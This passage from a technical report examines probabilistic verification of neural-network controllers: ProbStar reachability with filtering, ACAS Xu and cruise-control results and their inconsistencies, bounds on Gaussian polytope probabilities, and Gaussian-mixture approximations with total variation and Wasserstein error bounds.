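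The triangle relaxation, which avoids such growth in worst-case analysis, cannot be applied directly to ProbStars. It adds variables that have no probability distribution, so the result is no longer a ProbStar and has no single probability.

*StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a Python tool of the same name that uses filtering instead. The user chooses a probability threshold, and the tool drops any set inside the network that falls below it, without propagating it further. The total probability of the remaining unsafe sets is a lower bound on the violation probability. Adding the probability of the dropped sets gives an upper bound, because in the worst case all of it was unsafe.

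A threshold of 0.001 drops both outer ProbStars of the running example at every step and leaves only the middle one. The dropped mass is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ at the first split and approaches 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ per split as the state spreads out. Over ten steps, which involve nine splits, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.0041. For the same ten steps, cutting the noise tails gave a bound of 0.20, and the radius formula gave 0.043. Over 100 steps, the filtered bound is about 0.052, whereas cutting the noise tails gives no useful bound, wherever the cut is made.

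The bound is still more than a thousand times too high, because filtering counts all the dropped probability as failure. The two outer sets at the first split hold 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the probability, but only 9 × 10⁻⁹ of that leaves the safe set in the next step. Dropping them also lowers the two-step lower bound by a tenth, so the bounds place the true value between 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ and 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

### The ACAS Xu experiments

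ACAS Xu is a family of small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and researchers often use it to test verification tools. The test concerns one pass through a network, with no plant and no time steps. Tran and colleagues gave the inputs a truncated Gaussian distribution and computed the probability that the output violates a given property. They ran 90 queries on 16 cores in about 24 hours, with single queries taking between five seconds and two hours. These are the results they print in full:

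| Property, network | Filter threshold | Output sets | Unsafe sets | Lower bound | Upper bound | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, network 1-6 | none | 376,352 | 80,621 | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,287 |
| 2, network 1-6 | 10⁻⁵ | 4,874 | 2,662 | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0538 | 228 |
| 3, network 1-7 | none | 500 | 500 | 0.98657 | 0.98657 | 7.5 |
| 3, network 1-7 | 10⁻⁵ | 190 | 190 | 0.98497 | 0.98531 | 6.6 |
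| 4, network 1-9 | none | 471 | 471 | 0.98924 | 0.98924 | 7.2 |
| 4, network 1-9 | 10⁻⁵ | 142 | 142 | 0.98924 | 0.98924 | 5.4 |

Property 2 is the hard case because only a tiny part of the input region leads to a violation. Exact analysis gives a violation probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, but this covers only inputs inside the truncated region, which holds 0.98657 of the Gaussian's mass. If every input outside that region caused a violation, the probability over all inputs would be about 0.0134, so almost all of this upper bound comes from the truncation.

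0.98657 is the fifth power of 0.9973, so the region evidently extends three standard deviations on either side of the mean in each of the network's five inputs. Extending it to five standard deviations would leave out a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻⁶. But a larger region crosses more of the boundaries where neurons switch on or off, and exact analysis already needs 376,352 sets for the current region.

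Filtering makes this query nearly six times faster but raises the upper bound from 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0538. The threshold of 10⁻⁵ is larger than the violation probability, so a single dropped set could have contained every violation. A useful upper bound on a rare event requires a threshold low enough that the total probability of the dropped sets is small compared with that of the event, and such a threshold saves much less computation.

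For comparison, the verification tool nnenum took 1.6 seconds to check whether property 2 holds, because it stops at the first counterexample. Computing a probability requires finding all of them.

### A disagreement with simulation

Tran and colleagues also estimated the probability for property 2 from ten million random inputs and got 4 × 10⁻⁷, or four violations. A probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ would give about 91 on average, a difference that chance cannot explain. Even the lower bound from the filtered run, 3.88 × 10⁻⁶, would give about 39.

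Truncation cannot explain the difference either. If few violations lie outside the truncated region, the estimate should change very little whether the samples came from the full Gaussian or only from that region. If many violations lie outside, sampling the full Gaussian should give a higher number than the exact analysis, but the simulation gave a lower one.

The simulation may have used a different distribution. If the violations lie far from the mean, a slightly smaller standard deviation in the sampler would make them much rarer. The numerical integration may also be inaccurate. The 80,621 unsafe sets have an average probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a tiny error of the same sign in each could produce the whole figure. The filtered run doesn't rule this out, since it presumably uses the same integration.

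The results for property 3 give some reason to suspect the integration. Every output set is unsafe, so the violation probability equals the mass of the input region, 0.98657. In simulation, all inputs also lead to violations. Yet the filtered run has an upper bound of 0.98531, which is unsound because it is below the exact value. Either the integration is off by about 0.001 in total, or the tool failed to add back some of the dropped mass.

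Tran and colleagues do not explain either discrepancy. The figure of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ is best read as an estimate until someone repeats the calculation with a proven bound on the integration error.

### A random start or fresh noise

In a control loop, it matters a great deal whether randomness enters once or at every step. If only the initial state is random, the number of predicate variables and the dimension of the integral stay the same throughout the run, although the number of inequalities grows.

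Fresh noise at each step adds new variables to the star set. The analyst writes the noise as w = Gν, where GGᵀ is the noise covariance and ν is a standard normal vector, then appends ν to the predicate variables α and the columns of G to the generator matrix. A plant with six state variables and noise on each gains 300 predicate variables in 50 steps, so the analyst needs the probabilities of polytopes with that many dimensions.

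The number of sets also grows much faster with noise. Suppose the running example had no noise and a random start with standard deviation 0.5. Running the loop k times would then give a function with 2k + 1 linear pieces and kinks at ±2, ±3 and so on up to ±(k + 1). Ten steps would need at most 21 ProbStars in one variable, compared with 19,683 in ten variables for the actual example. The failure probability would also be 2 × 10⁻⁹ for every horizon, because the controller moves every state closer to zero, so the state could only be unsafe if it started unsafe.

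The published closed-loop experiments use a random initial state. Tran states the probabilities for a given initial set X₀ and propagates that set through the loop without adding noise at each step. The cruise-control results below also fit this reading and would be hard to explain if noise were added at each step. ProbStars can represent the problem posed at the start of this report, but these experiments do not show how well they work on it.

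### ProbStar Temporal Logic

Some safety properties depend on how the state changes over time, such as whether two cars are too close for only a moment or for several seconds. Temporal logic expresses such properties formally, using operators such as "always" and "eventually" that apply over a range of time steps. ProbStar Temporal Logic defines these operators in terms of ProbStars, so that each statement has a probability.

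A trace is the list of ProbStars X₀, X₁, …, X_T for successive times along one branch of the analysis, all functions of the same α. A condition such as "the gap at step 7 is below 20 metres" is a linear inequality on the state at step 7, and substituting c + Vα for the state turns it into a linear inequality on α. "Always" requires the inequalities for all the steps in its range to hold together, so they define a single, smaller ProbStar. "Eventually" requires the condition to hold at at least one step in its range, which gives a union of ProbStars, one for each step.

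StarV first rewrites the statement as a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must all hold, and then fills in the inequalities from the traces. The result is a union of ProbStars S₁, …, Sₙ.

The sets in the union can overlap, since the same trajectory may be unsafe at step 3 and at step 4. Adding up their probabilities would count it twice. The inclusion–exclusion formula corrects for this:

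P(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ) = Σ P(Sᵢ) − Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ) + Σ P(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ ∩ Sₖ) − …,

where the sums run over all pairs, triples and so on. Each intersection is another ProbStar, with the inequalities of both or all of its members.

In the running example, the state is outside the safe set with probability 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ at step 1 and 8.53 × 10⁻⁸ at step 2. The probability that it is outside at both steps is 7 × 10⁻¹¹. The formula again gives 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, and subtracting the overlap barely changes the result because excursions are short. The overlaps are much larger when two cars stay too close for several steps.

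For a union of n sets, this formula has up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms, which is about a billion for n = 30. StarV therefore also has an approximate version that computes only a lower and an upper bound. Tran gives the largest P(Sᵢ) as a lower bound, and the sum of the P(Sᵢ) is always an upper bound.

The analyst can find the failure probability without inclusion–exclusion by computing the probability that the state is always safe and subtracting it from 1. The always-safe condition needs only one ProbStar per branch, and the branches do not overlap. However, finding a failure probability of 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ this way requires computing the probability of safety accurately to about nine decimal places.

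### The cruise-control runs

Tran and colleagues tested the logic on an adaptive cruise control system, in which a neural network adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car in front. They compared the logic with an earlier neurosymbolic method, which combines the control loop and the property into one large network and computes how far the property is from being violated.

| Time steps | ProbStar Temporal Logic, seconds | Neurosymbolic method, seconds | Probability of satisfying the property |
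|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 13.5 | 0.9512 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 76 | 0.9512 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 137 | 0.9512 |
| 50 | 29 | 357 | 0.9512 |

Fifty steps take about 16 times as long as 10, which is much slower growth than the tripling per step in the running example with fresh noise. This may be because the initial set is small and crosses few of the network's switching boundaries.

The probability of 0.9512 is probably the mass of the truncated initial set, rather than a sign of a 5% risk of violation. A four-dimensional Gaussian cut off at 2.5 standard deviations in each direction keeps 0.9512 of its mass. The neurosymbolic method also found a positive margin of at least 24 at every horizon, which means that every trajectory from its initial set satisfies the property. If the same is true here, the analysis found no violations, and the remaining 0.0488 is the part of the Gaussian it did not examine.

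The constant value also suggests that these runs did not draw new noise at each step. If the tool had truncated even one noise component at 2.5 standard deviations in every step, the probability mass left after 50 steps would be about 0.51.

Tran reports a more puzzling result from another cruise-control test. The property is that at some time within the first T steps, the gap falls below a safe distance and stays below it for the next five steps. The safe distance is 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The probability is between 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ and 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ for T = 10, between 0.01902 and 0.01907 for T = 20, and between 0.0121 and 0.0125 for T = 30.

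The drop from T = 20 to T = 30 is impossible if only T changed. Any trajectory that meets the condition within 20 steps also meets it within 30, so the probability can only rise or stay the same. The intervals do not overlap, so at least one is wrong or the runs differed in some other way.

One possible cause is that the trace stops at step T, which would leave no later steps on which to check the five-step condition. A trajectory that becomes unsafe at step 20 and recovers at step 22 would then count for T = 20 but not for T = 30. Filtering could also be the cause if the longer run dropped more sets and did not add their probability mass back to the upper bound. Tran's slides give neither the trace length nor the filter settings, so both explanations are guesses.

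### Networks and plants that fit

The method requires the control loop to be piecewise linear. StarV computes probabilities for networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU (which has a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs) and saturating linear activations. It handles sigmoid and tanh only in its worst-case analysis, because curved activations can't be split into finitely many linear pieces and they turn a Gaussian into a non-Gaussian distribution.

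The plant must be linear for the same reason. A simple model of a car following another in a straight lane meets this requirement, but a model of an aircraft or vehicle whose heading changes does not, because its position depends on sines and cosines. High dimension is less of an obstacle than nonlinearity. Tran and colleagues verified nine linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions, though these had no neural networks. In principle, an engineer could replace a nonlinear plant with a neural network model of its dynamics that uses ReLU activations. The whole loop would then be piecewise linear, but there would be many more neurons to split.

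In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid the restriction on activations by dividing up the input space instead of following the network's linear pieces. They cover most of the input distribution with boxes and use CROWN to classify each one as safe, unsafe or undecided. The probability of a box aligned with the Gaussian's principal axes is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, which can be computed very accurately. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound.

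Li and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly splits the undecided box with the largest probability. To choose where to split, it samples points in the box, favours those whose outputs lie close to the safety boundary, and fits a regression tree, which divides the box along the coordinate axes. This produces small boxes near the boundary and leaves large ones elsewhere. They report speed-ups of up to ten times over basic methods that split boxes without this guidance.

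Probabilistic star methods analyse a single pass through a network with random inputs, as in the ACAS Xu test. For a control loop with new noise at each step, the inputs would include every noise draw up to the horizon. A six-dimensional plant would need boxes in 60 dimensions after ten steps.

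## Computing the Gaussian probability of a polytope

The probability of a ProbStar is the probability that a Gaussian vector satisfies a set of linear inequalities. A failure bound that sums these probabilities is sound only if each one has a proven bound.

For a vector z of n independent standard normal variables, the quantity to compute is

P(Az ≤ b) = (2π)^(−n/2) ∫ exp(−(z₁² + … + zₙ²)/2) dz, over all z with Az ≤ b.

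Whitening reduces the problem for a Gaussian with correlated variables to one with independent variables. If α has mean μ and covariance Σ = LLᵀ, then α = μ + Lz, where the entries of z are independent standard normals, and the inequalities Cα ≤ d become CLz ≤ d − Cμ. *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Evaluating Multivariate Gaussian Probabilities* (2018) starts with this step and then rewrites the integral as a recursion.

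When the inequalities only limit each zᵢ to an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ], the region is a box and the integral is the product of the factors Φ(uᵢ) − Φ(lᵢ). Standard software computes the error function in Φ(x) = (1 + erf(x/√2))/2 to machine precision, but according to *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (2011), no similarly powerful algorithm exists for several variables at once. If the region has a sloped face, the limits on one variable depend on the others, so the integral no longer splits into factors. Correlation causes the same difficulty, because whitening turns a box in correlated variables into a region with sloped faces.

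### Sampling one variable at a time

The standard numerical method is one that Genz published in 1992. Suppose x is a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance Σ, and each component must lie between given limits. The Cholesky factorisation writes Σ as LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal, so x = Lz. The limits on x₁ then involve only z₁, those on x₂ involve only z₁ and z₂, and so on. The method works through the variables in that order:

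1. Find the interval allowed for z₁ and compute its probability.
2. Draw z₁ from the normal distribution restricted to that interval.
3. Insert the draw into the next pair of limits, which gives an interval for z₂, and repeat until the last variable.
4. Multiply the interval probabilities.

The expected value of this product is exactly the probability sought, so the average over many runs is an unbiased estimate.

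The two-step ProbStars of the running example already have this triangular form. For the middle ProbStar, failure on the upper side at step 2 means −4 ≤ α₁ ≤ 4 and 0.5α₁ + α₂ ≥ 6. After drawing α₁, the method multiplies the probability of the first interval, 0.99994, by Φ(0.5α₁ − 6). The second factor is 10⁻⁹ at α₁ = 0 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ at α₁ = 4. The true probability is 3.83 × 10⁻⁸, and most of it comes from values of α₁ around 2.4, which are seldom drawn. The standard deviation of a single product, computed by numerical integration, is nine times its mean, so 10,000 random draws give a relative standard error of about 9%.

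Quasi-random points reduce this error by covering the space more evenly than independent draws. Genz and Bretz recommend points whose coordinates are the fractional parts of multiples of √2, √3, √5 and so on, shifted by a random amount. The error falls like (ln n)^d/n for n points in d dimensions, instead of 1/√n. Twelve random shifts give twelve averages, and their spread indicates the remaining error.

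This spread is itself an estimate. Botev (2016), in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions*, warns that the observed variance of Genz's estimator can be very small while the true variance is huge. This happens when rare draws account for most of the probability and the sample contains none of them.

### Minimax tilting, and an upper bound that needs no samples

Botev's remedy is to draw each z_k from a normal distribution with a shifted mean μ_k, restricted to the same interval, and to correct for the shift. One run then returns exp(ψ(z; μ)), where

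ψ(z; μ) = −zᵀμ + ‖μ‖²/2 + Σ ln(Φ(u_k − μ_k) − Φ(l_k − μ_k)),

and l_k and u_k are the limits on z_k given the earlier draws. He chooses the shift μ that makes the largest possible value of ψ over the region as small as possible, which is why he calls the method minimax tilting. Since ψ is concave in z and convex in μ, this problem has a unique solution (z*, μ*) that a standard solver can find. In the example, the best shift for α₁ is about 2.5, close to the values that matter most.

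The average of exp(ψ) equals the true probability for every choice of μ, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. This gives a deterministic upper bound:

P ≤ exp(ψ(z*; μ*)).

Any μ gives a valid bound, so finding the best one isn't necessary. Only the maximum over z needs a proof, and concavity helps here too, since every tangent plane to ψ lies above ψ. Botev also derives a deterministic lower bound by fitting a distribution with independent components to the restricted Gaussian.

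*The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* compares the methods on the cube [0, 1]^d with correlated variables, using 10,000 quasi-random points. The percentages are estimated relative errors.

| Dimension | Proven lower bound | Genz | Minimax tilting | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.338 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3493 × 10⁻⁶ (0.03%) | 1.3490 × 10⁻⁶ (0.003%) | 1.454 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50 | 5.925 × 10⁻³¹ | 6.137 × 10⁻³¹ (0.7%) | 6.188 × 10⁻³¹ (0.05%) | 9.368 × 10⁻³¹ |
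| 100 | 2.18 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 2.351 × 10⁻⁶¹ (3%) | 2.384 × 10⁻⁶¹ (0.2%) | 5.50 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| 250 | 1.087 × 10⁻¹⁵² | 1.359 × 10⁻¹⁵² (15%) | 1.357 × 10⁻¹⁵² (0.6%) | 1.120 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ |

In ten dimensions the proven bounds are within 9% of each other, and in 250 they differ by a factor of ten. Tilting's advantage over Genz's method is largest far from the mean. For 100 random correlation matrices in 100 dimensions, with every variable required to exceed 1, the median relative error was 0.077% for tilting and 26% for Genz's method. Tilting took about 20% longer in a similar test, and the computation time of both methods grows with the cube of the dimension. Botev considers his method generally reliable up to about 100 dimensions, but a problem with six noise variables over 50 steps would have 300.

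He also uses the upper bound to construct a confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its mean. The inequality requires the range of a single estimate. Botev's formula starts this range at the proven lower bound on P, but a single estimate can be smaller than that. The inequality justifies his more conservative option, which starts the range at 0. Then about 86,000 tilted draws determine the example's 3.83 × 10⁻⁸ to within 1%, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Without tilting, the same guarantee would take about 50 billion draws. Either way, the result holds only with a stated confidence, so it is weaker than a proof.

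Botev's setup allows no more pairs of limits than variables. The running example meets this condition at any horizon, because each step adds one noise variable and one interval for the state. But a ProbStar from a network with five inputs and hundreds of neurons can have far more inequalities than variables. The analyst can still get an upper bound on the probability by dropping inequalities, because this can only enlarge the set.

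### Half-space bounds

Dropping all inequalities but one leaves a half-space, whose probability requires a single value of Φ. If aᵢ is the i-th row of A, then

1 − Σ Φ(−bᵢ/‖aᵢ‖) ≤ P(Az ≤ b) ≤ the smallest Φ(bᵢ/‖aᵢ‖).

The lower bound is the union bound applied to the ways of violating an inequality. The upper bound works well when one face is much farther from the mean than the others, as in the middle set of the running example. When two faces matter together, tilting is better:

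| Set, upper side at step 2 | True probability | Half-space bound | Tilting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, α₁ from −4 to 4 | 3.83 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Outer, α₁ from 4 to 6 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

Taking the better bound for each set, doubling to account for the lower side, and adding the failure probability of step 1 gives a two-step failure bound of 9.2 × 10⁻⁸. The true value is 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, so integration over ProbStars can produce a tight, sound bound, at least when there are few sets.

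These figures still rely on the computer's values of Φ. Interval arithmetic makes them rigorous by storing a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounding outwards after each operation. For tail probabilities there is also an elementary enclosure. With φ the standard normal density and x > 0,

φ(x) · x/(1 + x²) ≤ Φ(−x) ≤ φ(x)/x.

At x = 6 this gives 9.85 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.013 × 10⁻⁹, and the true value, 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰, lies between them. The program should compute small tail probabilities directly, because obtaining them by subtracting two numbers close to 1 destroys their accuracy. Beyond about 8.5 standard deviations, double precision rounds the error function to exactly 1, so subtraction gives a probability of 0 for any interval beyond that point.

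### Boxes inside and outside a triangle

Half-space bounds are loose when no single face dominates. For two independent standard normal variables and the triangle x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + y ≤ 1, the upper bound is the smallest half-space probability, 0.5, and the lower bound is negative. Four copies of the triangle form a square that becomes an axis-aligned box when rotated by 45°, so the exact probability is erf(0.5)²/4 ≈ 0.0677. *Holonomic gradient method for the probability content of a simplex region* (2015) treats general triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts by solving differential equations instead of sampling, but an ordinary numerical solver gives no proven bound on the error.

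Boxes give proven bounds on the probability of any shape. The square [0, 1]² contains the triangle and has probability 0.3413² = 0.1165. The square [0, ½]² lies inside the triangle and has probability 0.1915² = 0.0367, so the triangle's probability is between 0.0367 and 0.1165.

To refine this, cut the outer square into four equal squares. The one at the origin is inside the triangle, the opposite one touches it only at a corner, and the sloped side crosses the other two. Discarding the opposite square lowers the upper bound to 0.0941. Cutting the two undecided squares into four in the same way improves both bounds:

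| Side of smallest square | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (inner square ½) | 0.0367 | 0.1165 | 0.0799 |
| ½ | 0.0367 | 0.0941 | 0.0574 |
| ¼ | 0.0528 | 0.0814 | 0.0286 |

From here on, each round roughly halves the gap and doubles the number of undecided squares. A gap of 10⁻⁶ would require over 100,000 undecided squares, which is still easy to compute. In n dimensions, however, the number of boxes along a sloped face grows like (1/h)^(n−1) for boxes of side h. In five dimensions, a side of 1/100 gives about 100 million boxes.

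### Verifiers that integrate while they split

A verifier can also avoid polytopes by using branch and bound to split the input space into boxes, as Li and colleagues do. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents a fast version called PV. PV is sound, unlike "probably sound" algorithms, whose proofs are valid only with a preset probability. On a set of robustness problems for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for the earlier tool SpaceScanner. No algorithm is likely to be fast on every network, because probabilistic verification is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

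Li and colleagues tested their boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, on property 2 for nine ACAS Xu networks. The guaranteed ranges for the probability of safety were 0.015 to 0.076 wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute in parallel. ProbStars with filtering gave ranges 0.046 to 0.120 wide in 145 to 747 seconds, and basic branch and bound did not finish within two hours. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the hulls gave wider ranges, with widths from 0.08 to 0.65, and the widest was too wide to show much about whether the controller is safe.

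Like ProbStars, *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits neurons instead of inputs, but it doesn't have to split every neuron. Each branch fixes some neurons as on or off. Linear relaxation then bounds the network's output and the input to each fixed neuron above and below by linear functions of the network's input. Requiring the lower bounds to be positive for the output and the neurons that are on, and the upper bounds to be negative for the neurons that are off, defines a polytope inside the set of inputs that belong to the branch and give a positive output. Swapping the lower and upper bounds defines a polytope that contains this set. The probabilities of the two polytopes bound the probability of the set, and the algorithm next splits the branch with the largest gap between them. Relaxation is an obstacle for ProbStars because it adds variables that have no distribution, but *BaB-prob*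 avoids this by writing all its bounds as functions of the original random inputs.

Wang and Tsiotras prove the algorithm sound and complete for ReLU networks. The proof assumes exact polytope probabilities, however, and their program estimates each one from 100,000 random samples. Its verdicts are therefore statistical, unlike PV's. They compared how often the tools could decide within 120 seconds whether a property holds with probability at least 0.95:

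| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob, splitting layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% (15 s) | 48% (64 s) |
| Control tasks (cersyve) | 2–5 | 92% (20 s) | 100% (9 s) |
| Text classification (safenlp) | 30 | 42% (74 s) | 99% (3 s) |
| Handwritten digits (relusplitter) | 784 | 19% (98 s) | 100% (1.8 s) |

Splitting neurons is far better when there are many inputs, as in a control loop with fresh noise at every step. Turning BaB-prob's results into proofs would require replacing the sampled probabilities with proven bounds, such as tilting or half-space bounds for the outer polytopes.

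### How errors add up over many sets

When K probabilities are summed and each is off by at most e, the total can be off by as much as Ke. The ten-step running example has 19,683 ProbStars at the last step, so guaranteeing a total error below 10⁻⁷ requires each probability to be accurate to about 5 × 10⁻¹². Independent random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only like √K, but bias in the integration routine and the widths of proven intervals do not cancel.

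If every probability is accurate to within 1% of its true value, then so is their sum, however many terms it has. A routine for estimating the probability of rare failures should therefore stop at a relative tolerance. If it stops at an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰, the error can be 10,000 times the probability itself.

Wang and Tsiotras control the summed error with Bernstein's inequality. Suppose the estimated lower bound on the probability of safety exceeds the required level by ε. With M samples per branch, the chance that the true lower bound is nevertheless too small is at most

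exp(−Mε²/(2V + 2ε/3)),

where V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the branches. They report confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴ for more than 99.5% of the verified problems. The calculation replaces V by an estimate. It also assumes a single check at the end, while the program goes on checking until it reaches the desired confidence, so the real confidence may be somewhat lower. For rare failures the sample size is the larger problem. Certifying a failure probability below 10⁻⁶ at the same confidence would take around 25 million samples per branch.

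Computing each box's probability exactly avoids sampling error, but the probabilities of the undecided boxes add up in the same way. Li and colleagues stop once no undecided box has a probability above 10⁻⁵, so their widest ACAS Xu range, 0.076, contains at least 7,600 undecided boxes. They also start from a bounded region that holds slightly more than 99.999% of the input probability. As with truncated ProbStars, the upper bound on failure cannot fall below the probability left out. For a failure probability as small as the running example's 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, the probability left out and the stopping threshold would both have to be several orders of magnitude smaller.

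## Gaussian mixtures with proven error bounds

Following every linear piece of the network makes the number of ProbStars grow exponentially with the horizon. Approximating the state's distribution at every step with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of Gaussian distributions, avoids this growth. A separate calculation then bounds the distance between the approximation and the true distribution.

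Figueiredo and colleagues gave the basic recursion in 2024. If Q(k) is the current approximation to the distribution of x(k), one step works like this:

1. Divide the state space into cells R₁, …, R_m and choose a point cᵢ in each.
2. Compute the probability πᵢ that Q(k) gives to each cell, and place all of it on cᵢ.
3. Run each point through the controller and the process to get F(cᵢ).
4. Add the noise, which turns each point into a Gaussian centred at F(cᵢ).

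The result is again a Gaussian mixture,

Q(k+1) = Σ πᵢ N(F(cᵢ), Σ),

and it has as many components as there are cells, however long the loop has been running. Building it only requires evaluating the network at m points. Bound propagation comes in later, to bound the error.

In the running example, x(1) is exactly Gaussian, so approximation begins at step 2. With cells 0.2 wide, the cell from 0.9 to 1.1 has probability 0.022 and contributes a Gaussian centred at 0.5 with that weight. The whole mixture gives about a 9 × 10⁻⁸ probability of being outside the safe set at step 2, compared with a true value of 8.5 × 10⁻⁸. This estimate is very good, but it is difficult to prove that it is close to the true value.

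### The total variation bound

The total variation (TV) distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the TV distance between the true distribution P(k) and the mixture Q(k) is at most t, the true probability of being unsafe at step k is at most the probability under Q(k) plus t.

The error at step k+1 has two parts, the error already present in Q(k) and the new discretisation error. To separate them, consider the distribution Q′ that would result from pushing Q(k) through the loop without rounding anything to a point. By the triangle inequality,

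TV(P(k+1), Q(k+1)) ≤ TV(P(k+1), Q′) + TV(Q′, Q(k+1)).

P(k+1) and Q′ come from applying the same transition kernel T to P(k) and Q(k). For any event A, the probabilities they assign to A differ by the integral of T(A | x) against the difference of P(k) and Q(k). Since T(A | x) lies between 0 and 1, this difference is at most TV(P(k), Q(k)). The transition therefore does not increase the existing error.

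Q′ and Q(k+1) differ because each x in cell Rᵢ should have produced a Gaussian centred at F(x), but the mixture uses one centred at F(cᵢ). The distance between two Gaussians with the same covariance is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where d is the distance between their centres measured in standard deviations of the noise. Taking the worst x in each cell gives

TV(P(k+1), Q(k+1)) ≤ TV(P(k), Q(k)) + Σ πᵢ · (2Φ(dᵢ/2) − 1),

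where dᵢ is the largest such distance in cell Rᵢ. A cell with little probability adds little error, even if F varies a lot inside it. Quiet noise makes the bound worse, because the same shift in the centre is then a larger number of standard deviations.

In the unsaturated part of the running example, a point in a cell of width 0.2 is at most 0.1 from the centre. F halves this distance, so the next mean moves by at most 0.05, or 0.1 standard deviations. The new error is 2Φ(0.05) − 1 ≈ 0.04 per step. After ten steps, nine of which involve rounding, the bound is 0.36.

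Such a bound is useless for an event with a probability of about one in a million. Reducing the ten-step error to 10⁻⁶ would require cells about 6 × 10⁻⁷ wide, which means more than ten million cells between −3 and 3. Computing the weights would then take around 10¹⁴ evaluations per step, because every component of the old mixture contributes to every new cell.

The bound of 0.04 is much larger than the actual total variation distance at step 2, which a calculation of the variances puts near 0.0006. The proof adds up the worst shifts as if they all pointed the same way, but points on the left of a cell move right and points on the right move left, so the errors largely cancel.

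### The Wasserstein bound

The total variation bound also ignores the dynamics. If the closed loop pulls all states together, the effect of an old error soon fades, but the recursion still carries the error forward in full. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025) criticise the earlier bound for this reason in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* and measure the error in Wasserstein distance instead.

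The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The 2025 experiments use the root mean square distance as the average. The recursion follows from pairing states. Draw X from the true distribution and Y from the mixture, jointly, so that their root mean square distance is W(k). Rounding Y to the point of its cell adds the quantisation error θ(k), the root mean square distance between Y and that point. Applying F multiplies the total by at most the Lipschitz constant L, and adding the same noise draw to both states leaves their distance unchanged. So

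W(k+1) ≤ L · (W(k) + θ(k)).

If L is below 1 and θ(k) never exceeds ε, the error settles at or below Lε/(1 − L), even over an infinite horizon. If L is above 1, the error grows exponentially.

The two 2025 papers treat the noise differently. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues allow noise to enter anywhere in the dynamics, so they round the noise to points as well, which makes their approximation a finite list of weighted points. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* assumes that the noise is additive and keeps it exact, so its approximation is a mixture. If the true noise may be up to a distance θ_w from the assumed noise, every step adds θ_w to the bound, and the limit for a contracting loop becomes (θ_w + Lε)/(1 − L). A finer grid reduces ε but not θ_w.

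In the running example, L = 1, so the old error never shrinks. F does shrink the new error, because the mixture is known and almost all of its mass lies where F has slope 0.5. Rounding to cells of width 0.2 gives a root mean square error of 0.058, which F halves to 0.029. The bound on W grows from 0.029 at step 2 to 0.26 at step 10.

### Local constants for a network

A single Lipschitz constant is as wasteful here as it was for the probabilistic radius. The 2025 paper by Figueiredo and colleagues replaces it with two numbers for each point cᵢ, chosen so that

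‖F(x) − F(cᵢ)‖² ≤ αᵢ‖x − cᵢ‖² + βᵢ for every x.

The next error is then at most the square root of α(W + θ)² + Σ πᵢβᵢ, where α is the largest αᵢ. Each offset βᵢ is weighted by the probability πᵢ of its cell, so a steep but improbable region can have αᵢ = 0 and a large βᵢ without increasing the bound much.

The algorithm considers only two choices for each point, a pure slope (αᵢ, 0) or a pure offset (0, βᵢ). It starts with a slope at every point, sorts the slopes, and replaces the largest with offsets one by one as long as the bound improves. To compute αᵢ and βᵢ, bound propagation encloses F(x) − F(c) on each region between two linear functions of x − c, whose matrices bound the slope, and between two constant vectors, which bound the offset.

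The printed formula takes the larger of the two matrices' norms. With several outputs, this can be too small by a factor of up to √2, because one output may be at its upper bound while another is at its lower bound. The square root of the sum of the two squared norms is always large enough.

The inequality must hold for every x, not only inside the cell, because the true distribution is uncertain once W is above zero. Offsets therefore help most when F is bounded, as it is after a layer of sigmoids. They do not help in the running example, where F keeps slope 1 out to infinity, so no finite offset allows an α below 1.

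### Outer cells, grids and compression

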